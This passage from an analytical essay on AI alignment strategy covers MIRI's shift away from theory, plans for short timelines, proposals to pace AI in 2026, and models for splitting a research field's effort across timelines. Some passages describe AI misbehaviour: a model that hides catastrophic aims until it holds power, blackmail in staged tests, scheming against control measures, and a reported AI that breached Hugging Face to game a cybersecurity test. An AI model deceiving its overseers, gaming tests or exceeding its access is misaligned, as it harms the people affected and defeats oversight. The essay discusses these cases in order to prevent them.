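| Error tolerance | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Value specification | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 |

The three most abstract areas did at least as well as Soares had forecast. The last two, which include most of the machine-learning agenda, mostly did worse. Soares was grading his own organisation, MIRI, and an area can score low because few people worked on it. Still, the theoretical work seems to have been going fairly well by MIRI's standards when MIRI changed its plans.

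By 2017, MIRI's research staff had moderately raised their probability of AGI before 2035, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI concluded that shorter timelines change which research can produce useful results in time, and make it more likely that AGI will resemble present-day machine learning. Christiano had made nearly the same argument a few months earlier.

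MIRI's next big project didn't follow from the second of those conclusions. In its own history, MIRI calls the research it began in 2017 "engineering-heavy". According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares was most excited about the search for new foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train neural networks. MIRI's researchers thought it was probably infeasible to align AI built with existing techniques, so they wanted to replace those techniques. MIRI's spending rose from $1.75 million in 2016 to $7.7 million in 2020, though the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

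In December 2020, Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether he and his colleagues had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time that might be left before AGI. He argued that because alignment research has a deadline, it is better to abandon a project that is moving too slowly and look for one with a real chance of success.

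In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and communications its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Some staff had lost more hope in a technical solution because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported more hope, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to slow AI down for a very long time.

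In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about agent foundations research producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

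MIRI based this decision on how much work it thinks remains as well as on its timelines. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. Greenblatt expects AI sooner than that and still does technical research, but he and MIRI differ more on how much work remains. In Soares's toy model, someone who started one of the 25-year pieces of work in 2014 would finish in 2039, just in time for AI in 2040 but seven years too late for AI in 2032.

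Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason, which would apply even with plenty of time. They think people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting to align superintelligence. One reader of MIRI's June newsletter was surprised that an organisation campaigning for a pause would drop its theorists, since the benefit of a pause is that people can use the time for something. The reader anticipated the reply that enhancement should come first, but thought smarter humans would still want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

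Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented from its new priorities. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and wanted to redirect it towards work that helps regulators, such as safety standards. A commenter on the strategy update thought technical alignment might still be solvable within ten years. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original approach, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. Conceptual breakthroughs can also come suddenly, as Einstein's did. This is a fair criticism of MIRI's confidence, but it is no reason to expect a breakthrough in time.

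### Planning for the methods at hand

In early 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a talk on how developers would try to align transformative AI if it came very soon. He described his job as making one period of a year or two go well, which would start with AI not being very important and end with the economy doubling every month or so. He assumed that a company would build its AI much as companies did at the time, by training it first on internet text and then on tasks that people score.

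He thought this could go wrong in two ways. People might give high scores to answers that manipulate them, because the model knows things about the consequences that they don't. Or the model might behave well throughout training, then do something catastrophic once it has real power, like the daughters who flatter King Lear until he gives them his kingdom.

Shlegeris wanted AI to help people evaluate AI as a way to deal with manipulation. He also wanted developers to catch models that were only pretending to behave well by staging situations in which a model believed it could do something catastrophic. King Lear could have similarly tested his daughters by pretending to hand over power and watching them for a week. Anthropic later ran roughly this kind of test, using fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail an engineer.

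He came to regret the relaxed tone of the talk. He estimated a roughly 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called that risk totally unacceptable. He kept working on the plan because he thought developers would probably do something even riskier without it.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made more specific assumptions in *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025. He imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. Because the timeline was so short, he assumed no major breakthroughs in alignment and no change of paradigm. AGI would be a transformer trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and researchers would have better versions of their existing tools.

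Hobbhahn thought such a company had to do at least two things: stop anyone from stealing its model's weights (the numbers that define the model), and ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research wasn't successfully scheming against it. That AI might then do the equivalent of 100 years of human safety research in less than a year.

His preferred defence depends on current language models doing much of their reasoning in words that people can read. He wanted companies to preserve this even if it doubled the cost of ordinary uses and made high-stakes uses five times as expensive. If they lost it anyway, they would fall back on control measures that assume the model is scheming. His plan therefore allowed for changes within the current paradigm but not for a new one, which was reasonable for a plan that ends in 2027. His assumptions about the paradigm and the date both look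 good so far. Developers still build their leading models within that paradigm, and Lifland and colleagues' November forecast is also for 2027.

Hobbhahn said his plan had almost no theoretical grounding, and plans like it also have practical weaknesses. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023 to try to solve alignment in four years. By June 2024, as MIRI's newsletter noted, the company had disbanded the team after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Research on the largest models depends on a company's hardware, whereas theorists can continue their work with very little computing power.

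### Why some people kept working on theory

Abram Demski was one of the theorists who left MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and hadn't secured new funding, but was mostly getting back to his research.

Christiano's Alignment Research Center also chose theory. Looking back on his talk, Shlegeris named the center's work as one way to get stronger evidence of safety than his own plan offered, because it seeks techniques backed by theoretical arguments that they will scale to arbitrarily powerful systems. Someone who expects such systems soon has a reason to want those arguments, even if it is easier to test current models.

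Open Philanthropy, a large funder, gave MIRI money despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. The head of Open Philanthropy's technical safety work discussed that research in 2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, well over half of what MIRI spent that year.

Another backer of unconventional research described two situations in which theory of agency would be most useful. In the first, progress in AI might stall for years, giving researchers time to design reliable agents. In the second, people might build modestly capable aligned AIs, agree on a moratorium on superintelligence, and have those AIs work out how to align a superintelligence. Existing theory would then help people judge the AIs' work.

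A critic replied that nobody can yet count on the time a moratorium would provide, so slow projects should wait until one happens. But the critic found the argument about judging AI's work the most persuasive reason for this kind of theory. Waiting could also backfire if the theory requires many steps that must be done in order, because researchers who start from nothing might get little done before a moratorium of a few years ends.

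One researcher who doubted that AGI was very likely to come soon argued for slow projects. If it arrived within five years, he or she reasoned, nobody would have solved alignment and most people couldn't help, so they might as well work on something that could help in 20 or 50 years. MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about the outcome if AGI arrived in five years, but they no longer thought it was likely to be 30 or more years away.

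### How far does the field lean towards current models?

Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time in the field in 2025. Dividing them between paradigm-specific work and general theory would require judging their work project by project, and some people would be hard to place even then. Wentworth, for example, trains neural networks to test a general theory.

Hiring is clearer evidence, because nearly everyone MATS interviewed for its 2024 report wanted experimenters. But hiring evidence barely covers independent theorists such as Demski.

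A single company's decision can now shift the balance between theory and work on current models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, equivalent to about a tenth of the 2025 field, from improving its models to alignment and related projects. Their experience is in pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, so most of them will presumably work on systems like Claude. The commenter on MIRI's strategy guessed that no more than 20 people had ever found an original line of attack. That is one person's guess about a much narrower group than all theorists, so we can't calculate a percentage from the two numbers, but they are consistent with a field that leans heavily towards current models.

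An organisation's total spending can also be misleading, because it hardly shows a change in what the money funds. MIRI, a major funder of theory, expected to spend $6.5 to $7 million in 2025, about as much as when alignment research was its main activity, but its new hiring was for communications and technical governance.

### Trying to change the date

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. By the end of that month, OpenAI had paused some training after an AI, acting on its own to score higher on a cybersecurity test, breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach forced the pause and that developers might have to slow down, according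 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

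In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project estimated the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this was slightly too low. The pause holds up one pretraining run while the rest of the company's research continues.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the effects of similar policies.

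| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
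| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A waiting period does more than a single pause because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. But Gould and Bostock point out that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they support each other less than they appear to.

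A few days make almost no difference to slow theoretical work. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, an extra year adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of finishing a five-year project in time. At that rate, two and a half days add 0.06 points and 126 days add about 3.

Anthropic's transfer of staff probably matters more than its pause. The pause gives all 1,100 people in the 2025 count two and a half extra days each, or about 7.5 person-years in total. The 100 people moved to alignment contribute more than 11 person-years in six weeks, and far more if they stay. But if Soares is right about serial depth, the new staff can't do much to speed up the hardest parts of theory.

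Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock thought his proposals would gain less time than that. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China. A slowdown that long would make general theory much more attractive. Whether the current paradigm lasted would depend on the terms, because developers could still change paradigms if the agreement limited large training runs but not research into new methods.

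### The bets of 2014 to 2016

When MIRI published its mathematical agenda, expert surveys put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt advised giving an early arrival more weight than its probability alone suggested. That advice looks good now that forecasters such as Kokotajlo think transformative AI will probably arrive before 2033. But it hasn't arrived yet, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a median of 2050, so the old surveys could still prove right.

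In 2016, Christiano bet that developers would build AI with existing techniques, and that prediction has held up well. No one yet knows whether he was also right that researchers can align such systems when they become transformative.

MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda relied on a similar guess about the technology. The guess was good, but MIRI dropped the work too early for anyone to tell what it would have achieved. A small programme can fail because two people leave, and the expected-value calculation leaves out that risk unless someone lowers the estimated chance of finishing.

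MIRI's mathematical agenda has missed its target, because developers are already making design decisions about very capable AI without the theory MIRI wanted them to have first. MIRI's warning that developers might get a long way with methods nobody understands has held up well. The theory could still prove useful if AI researchers finish it, as Vladimir_Nesov hopes, or if powerful AI arrives decades from now and works differently from language models.

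In 2014, Ord advised spending the early years mostly on recruiting people and building up resources. That would have been sensible whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and the field's current shortage of senior researchers suggests that more early recruiting would have helped. The main reason to doubt this is that some people who joined the field, such as those behind WebGPT, probably brought powerful AI closer.

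## How should a research field divide its effort across short and long timelines?

A researcher who splits each week between language models and the theory of agency will probably do neither very well, so most people should specialise. But a field of a thousand people can prepare for short and long timelines at the same time. Work on current models is mostly preparation for short timelines, and slow theoretical work is mostly preparation for long ones, though neither match is exact.

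### Why everyone shouldn't choose the best project

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, an influential paper in the philosophy of science, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at the structure and build physical models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

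Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the community would have done better if a few of them had built models. In one version of Kitcher's argument, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where *p* is the best the method could do with unlimited staff and *k* is how quickly it responds to extra people. If there are *N* people and at most one of two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the first is

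n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With ten chemists and invented values of 0.2 for *k*, 60% for crystallography's ceiling and 30% for model-building's, the formula gives 6.7 crystallographers, so seven chemists should use crystallography and three should build models. Their chance of success is 59%, compared with 52% if all ten use crystallography. If there were only three chemists, they should all use crystallography, because the third crystallographer would still add more to the chance of success than the first model-builder.

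Like the chemists, researchers who share a forecast will all choose the same project if they calculate its expected value without considering what their colleagues are working on.

Not every formal argument for diversity has held up. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (*Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, 2015) identify errors in a 2009 model by Weisberg and Muldoon and argue that it fails to show that dividing labour helps a community find knowledge. The argument from diminishing returns doesn't depend on that model, though it does assume that additional effort on the same work achieves progressively less.

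### The best division for a whole field

Suppose AI arrives either early or late. Give each scenario a weight, which is its probability times its leverage, and scale the two weights so that they add up to 1. Leverage here has to leave out how crowded a scenario is, because the formula deals with that separately. If the field puts a share *x* of its effort into the early scenario and returns are logarithmic, the total value is, up to a constant,

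w(early) · ln x + w(late) · ln(1 − x)

Moving a little more effort to the early scenario changes this at the rate w(early)/x − w(late)/(1 − x), which is zero when *x* equals w(early). So the best share of effort for each scenario equals its weight. The same formula applies to the lineage of agents that survived by splitting 70 to 30.

For example, suppose AI has a 50% chance of arriving early, and work aimed at early arrival is 1.5 times as useful as work aimed at late arrival because people can see better what is needed. (The 1.5 was the median estimate of nearsightedness in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 survey.) The weights and the best shares of effort are then both 60% for early arrival and 40% for late arrival.

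If the field spends a share x of its effort on the early scenario and returns are constant, the total value is w(early)·x + w(late)·(1 − x). The field should then put all its effort into the scenario with the larger weight, even if the weights are 51 and 49. Square-root returns give a less extreme split, with shares proportional to the squares of the weights.

| Returns to effort | Best split if weights are 60/40 | Best split if weights are 90/10 |
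|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| Square root | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| Constant | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Under logarithmic returns, small mistakes in dividing effort do little harm. If the weights are 60/40, a field that splits 70/30 does as well as a correctly divided field with 2% fewer people. The loss is equivalent to 10% of the field at 80/20, 27% at 90/10, and 69% at 99/1. A field can therefore work with rough weights, as long as it doesn't almost abandon a scenario that matters.

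#### When returns are logarithmic

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt extends the earlier argument for logarithmic returns from one problem of unknown difficulty to a field with many separate problems. If their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, there may be about as many problems that take 10 to 100 days as problems that take 100 to 1,000. If the harder ones aren't also more valuable, each tenfold increase in total work yields roughly the same benefit.

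He tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people working on all of them at once. Doubling the total work from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of extra work by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 for a pure logarithm. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9, so the logarithmic approximation was quite good.

The logarithmic rule, under which each doubling of a field's resources adds about the same value, can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and where one discovery is worth far more than the next. Alignment theory could plausibly have both problems. A commenter on the rule gave the example of funding a vaccine at the start of the COVID pandemic. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion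 would have made a real difference.

Kitcher also analysed methods that make little progress until enough people join. If a field has two such methods and less than half the field can get nearly everything out of either one, it should put enough people on each to do so. If that takes the whole field or more, everyone should work on the better method. So if general theory needs a critical mass, giving it 5% of the field could be the worst choice, since that would take people away from other work without being enough to make much progress.

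#### People who haven't joined yet

If AI arrives late, people who aren't in the field yet will do much of the work on that scenario. Suppose the early scenario has 40% of the weight and the late one 60%, and effort should be split in proportion. Today's researchers have 100 units of effort, and newcomers will add another 100 if AI arrives late. Of the combined 200 units, 80 should go to the early scenario and 120 to the late one. Newcomers will supply 100 of those 120, so today's researchers should spend 80 units on the early scenario and 20 on the late one.

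A field that puts much more effort into preparing for an early arrival may therefore be dividing its effort correctly, even if most of its members think a late one is more important. But this assumes that newcomers' work can replace work done today. If the late scenario depends on a theory that takes 20 years of consecutive steps, newcomers can't make up for a late start.

### The choice for one person

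One person can hardly change the field's overall division, so they should put all their effort where an extra unit does the most good. With logarithmic returns, that is the scenario where

weight / current share of effort

is highest. If the weights are 60/40 and the field has split 80/20, the ratios are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the early scenario and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the late one. The next person should work on the late scenario, even though it has the smaller weight. In a field of 1,000 people, so should the next 333, after which the field is at 60/40 and newcomers can choose either.

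Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model uses the same rule, since it divides each scenario's probability and usefulness by the total work it will get.

People also differ in what they are good at. In the example, an hour of work is worth about 2.7 times as much in the smaller group, so someone three times as productive with language models as with theory should still choose language models. A researcher equally good at both should join the smaller group.

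### Ord on hedging and betting

A hedge protects against a scenario that the field might otherwise be unprepared for, while a bet gives up a good deal elsewhere in the hope that one scenario happens. In the 60/40 example, where early arrival has a 50% chance, putting 60% of effort into preparing for it is a sensible hedge, but putting in 90% would be a bet.

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against advanced AI arriving early, when society will be least prepared. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing, but he sees many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones.

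He made a similar point in the debate thread run by Tremlett, where he said it applied mainly to effective altruists and people close to them. He wrote that it might also apply to the AI safety and governance communities, but that most citizens and politicians don't give long timelines too little weight.

Ord's case for work aimed at long timelines starts from how different the world may be by then. By 2035, an investment bubble may have burst and brought down today's leading AI companies, and American export controls may have pushed China into building its own chip industry. Unemployment could be above 10%, which would change what voters will accept. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world and more open to ones that wouldn't work yet. That advice counts against work that depends on the details of one family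 of language models.

Ord lists valuable projects that take years: foundational research, a doctorate, founding an organisation, training students and writing a book. When he began *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, he worried that AGI was too close for it to matter. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have an impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

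The 80% figure depends on his forecast. Kokotajlo's median that month was 2030, about four years away, and he gave AI a 63% chance of arriving before January 2033. With those odds, a new book would keep more than a third but less than half of its value.

Ord acknowledges another disadvantage, which can be larger. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so direct work is worth more now. If the field's total work grows by 25% a year, it triples in five years, and with logarithmic returns an hour of work then does a third as much good. After including the chance that the work comes too late, an hour then is worth about a quarter as much as an hour now. The book would therefore have to lead other people to do about four times as much work as its author could have done directly.

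Some projects that take years to pay off grow a great deal. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance about ten years before Ord wrote, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes were picked in hindsight, though, and many new organisations and fields never grow. Ord guesses that when the option someone would choose before considering AI timelines takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for timelines.

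One reader doubted that the field was hedging well even against AI arriving early. This reader thought too many people were trying to solve alignment and too few were trying to delay AI, even though alignment is less likely to be solved in time if AI comes soon. If so, counting everyone who works on current models as part of the hedge would exaggerate how well protected the field is.

### The reply that most people should focus on short timelines

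Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote the leading reply on LessWrong. He thinks most people should focus on short timelines because of how likely they are, how much leverage they offer, and how well the work transfers if AI arrives later. In a footnote, he added that "most people" could mean most of the available labour, weighted by quality. His claim therefore also applies to how the field divides its effort, and it leaves room for a minority to prepare for a late arrival.

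Much of the difference between Greenblatt and Ord comes from their forecasts. Ord puts about 20% on the next five years, while Greenblatt puts about 50% on AI research being fully automated in that time. If work on an early arrival has 1.5 times the leverage, the logarithmic rule gives it 27% of the field's effort on Ord's forecast and 60% on Greenblatt's. With three times the leverage, the shares are 43% and 75%. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts concern different events, but it shows that people who agree about leverage can still want to divide the field's effort quite differently.

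Ord and Greenblatt also disagree about how much to defer to other experts. Ord thinks that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should lead everyone to a broad distribution over timelines. Greenblatt says deference makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but also raises his probability of a very early arrival, so it changes little about what he would do.

Another reader doubted that work aimed at short timelines does little harm if AI arrives late. This reader argued that companies such as Anthropic justify building frontier AI by saying that it could come soon and that they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then they push the frontier forward. The objection is strongest for research that also makes models more useful, such as WebGPT.

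#### When the important decisions happen

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, proposes weighting periods by how important their decisions will be for AI's effects, since the most important decisions may come before or after AI reaches a given level. Greenblatt's forecasts illustrate the difference. He gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance by about March 2031, but in conversation he endorsed placing 60% of the importance after 2032.

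| Period | Importance | Leverage multiplier | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The multipliers make the period before 2029 the most valuable one to work on, even though it has the least importance. They are crudely adapted from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey, and tlevin warns that they may be totally wrong. With multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds instead of 3 and one third, the shares would be nearly equal, at 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%.

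The multipliers also include neglectedness, so the shares are a better guide to where extra effort is valuable now than to how the field should ultimately divide its effort. Still, tlevin isn't sure the field's actual division is far from these figures, a more favourable view than Ord's.

A footnote in the same post applies the idea to research. Research aimed at a late arrival of AI has two disadvantages, because more people will be working on the problem by then and because it has to speculate about how AI will be built. The second disadvantage applies fully to attempts to guess the next paradigm, but less to general theory, which researchers design not to depend on such guesses.

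### Switching plans, slow work and the chance of success

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney, who does grantmaking and research at the AI safety funder Macroscopic, collects arguments for prioritizing short timelines and for prioritizing long ones. Several concern leverage, such as neglect and the value of the future. Others concern whether a field can change its plans and whether it is likely to succeed.

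Moving from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans is generally easier than the reverse. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, a group that had prepared for it still has time to make a new plan, but a group that had prepared for 2045 would not have time if it learned in 2029 that transformative AI was a year away.

But some work can't be hurried at the end. Delaney gives the example of community building, which takes years of sequential effort. Theory can have the same problem. Suppose a theory needs ten years of work and AI will arrive in 2038, Ord's median estimate. Researchers who start now will finish at the end of 2036. If they first spend three years preparing for an early arrival, they will finish at the end of 2039, too late. So the ability to switch is a good reason to put flexible people on early scenarios first, but a poor reason to stop slow theory and plan to restart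 it later.

Two of the arguments seem to conflict because they start from different estimates of how likely disaster is. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from advanced AI arriving unusually early, and so focus on those scenarios. Delaney calls this "firefighting". Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may instead focus on later scenarios, where people have a chance of preventing it. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs".

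Both follow from an S-shaped success curve. On the standard logistic curve, if the current chance of success is *Q*, a little more preparation raises it in proportion to

Q(1 − Q)

which is largest at 50% and small near 0% and 100%. An optimist might give success an 80% chance if AI comes early and 98% if it comes late. The values are then 0.16 and 0.02, so extra preparation does eight times as much good in the early case. A pessimist might put the chances at 1% and 20%. The values are 0.01 and 0.16, and extra preparation does 16 times as much good in the late case. Two people with the same timeline could reasonably work on opposite ends of it.

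An 80,000 Hours interview with Greenblatt opens by arguing against playing to your outs, criticising the safety community for focusing too much on overly optimistic worlds when much of the risk is in desperate ones. On the logistic curve, this criticism is right if the desperate worlds have something like a 20% chance of success, but not if they have close to none. People who agree on timelines can still disagree about that chance.

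Delaney also lists other reasons to favour later dates: many people in the field are junior and will have more influence in ten years, and the current US administration may be unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation.

Delaney thinks the case for focusing on earlier scenarios is somewhat stronger and suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline. Interpolating between published figures puts that percentile at early 2029 for Kokotajlo's March forecast, around 2033 for Ord's, and the mid-2040s for the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert. If today's paradigm is replaced at the rate used earlier, 0.1 a year, it has about an 80% chance of lasting until the first date, 50% until the second and 16% until the third. People with different forecasts who followed this rule of thumb would therefore choose very different research.

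Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and doesn't want everyone to apply it. People at AI developers or in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and people still at school should concentrate on longer ones, even if both groups have the same forecast.

### A model of when to spend money

Money can wait for a late scenario in a way that a researcher's hours can't. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, calculated how fast funders should use it up. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year, the funder spends some on research, some on influence over AI developers, and saves the rest:

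dM/dt = rM − x(research) − x(influence)

*M* is the money left, *r* its growth rate and each *x* a rate of spending. Spending builds up stocks of research and influence, with diminishing returns, and both stocks can also lose value over time. Together they determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The funder then chooses the schedule that maximises

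∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−δt) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and δ is a discount rate, set at 2% a year, for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

The main inputs were $4 billion in starting money, growth of 20% a year falling to 8.5%, and an assumption that doubling research spending makes the stock of research grow 23% faster. Cook guessed these values and said he spent at least five minutes on each, and only five on some. The table gives the best average spending rate until 2030, as a share of the funder's money.

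| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% a year | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5–6.5% |

Actual spending was at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should probably spend faster. A hard problem requires fast spending if AGI is close, because a small effort would barely raise the chance of success. If AGI is far away, difficulty instead favors saving, which can pay for a much larger effort later.

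In November 2022, they added a version that treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain. With a constant spending rate, the best choice was 4 to 6% a year, which is above actual spending but far below the highest rates in the table. Another spending model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never gave a best rate above 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. The advice to spend faster looks more reliable than the specific rates.

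#### What has dated

Of the $32.3 billion in effective altruism money that they counted, $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's. His cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. In their calculation, a funder with much less money saves more at first, so the loss is a reason to spend more slowly.

Timelines have since shortened. When they wrote, Metaculus had a median of 2040 for AGI, and they treated a median of 2030 as an extreme case. That is now an ordinary forecast, and 2030 is about three years away instead of eight. Their assumptions that AI wouldn't help with research and that spending couldn't delay AGI also look less plausible after the events of 2026.

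Even then, their estimate for research on current models was rough. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. This means the research would lose value at a rate of 0.04 to 0.16 a year over those 28 years, a range that includes the 0.1 used in this report's worked example. They used only 0.03 for research as a whole, so someone who funds mainly work on current models should assume a faster loss.

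An alternative version of their model is closer to the choice between kinds of work. In it, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up to produce things that help immediately but soon lose their value. One of their examples of this short-lived help is putting safety ideas into practice on current systems. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan initially used up to about 3% of the stock each year. With a median of 2030, it used 5 to 10%. Their timelines allowed almost no chance of AGI within the first few years, and they noted that a higher chance would justify using the stock faster at the start.

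One reviewer thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One mistake concerned spending after a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is about to arrive. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending, though he hadn't yet checked every criticism.

#### How precise does the forecast have to be?

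In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) considered a funder unsure whether to believe a forecast with a median of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier forecast barely changed the best schedule or its value. Being nearly certain of the wrong forecast lost much more value. According to the summary, a funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast and switched to the earlier one gained about 40%, while the opposite switch gained about 20%. When success was hard, misplaced certainty in the earlier forecast lost the most value.

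This fits the earlier calculation for a field, in which 60/40 was the best split, a 70/30 split lost little value, and a 99/1 split lost a great deal. A funder or a field can work from a rough forecast as long as it doesn't treat one date as certain.

### Where the portfolio picture breaks down

The rules treat each project as belonging to one scenario, but many projects help in several. If the field has reached the best split of 60/40, an extra unit of early work is worth 0.6/0.6 = 1, and an extra unit of late work is worth 0.4/0.4 = 1. A project that does 60% as much good as a specialised one in either scenario is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, more than either specialised project. Work on a result that depends on deep learning but not on language models might be such a project. A reader commenting on Delaney's post suggested scoring each type of work in every timeline to find the types that are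 useful in all of them.

A project's value also depends on what else the field is working on. Twenty safety methods that all require models to reason in readable text are much less diverse than they look, because one change by developers could make all of them fail. Projects can also make each other more valuable. For example, Wentworth's theory of abstraction has to be tested on trained networks, so cutting the experimental work would also reduce the value of the theory. The simple rule can't represent either case, because it gives each scenario a fixed weight and adds the results.

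Nobody controls the whole budget. Kitcher wrote of a philosopher-monarch who assigns scientists to projects, and Cook and Corlouer wrote of a single funder. Real scientists respond to grants, prizes and prestige, and *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes the resulting coordination as "neither planned nor explicit". Such coordination can work well, but it can also overshoot. If a field of 1,000 people should move from an 80/20 split between early and late scenarios to 60/40, 200 people need to switch. If 400 read the same persuasive essay and switch, the split becomes 40/60 and the early scenario is neglected.

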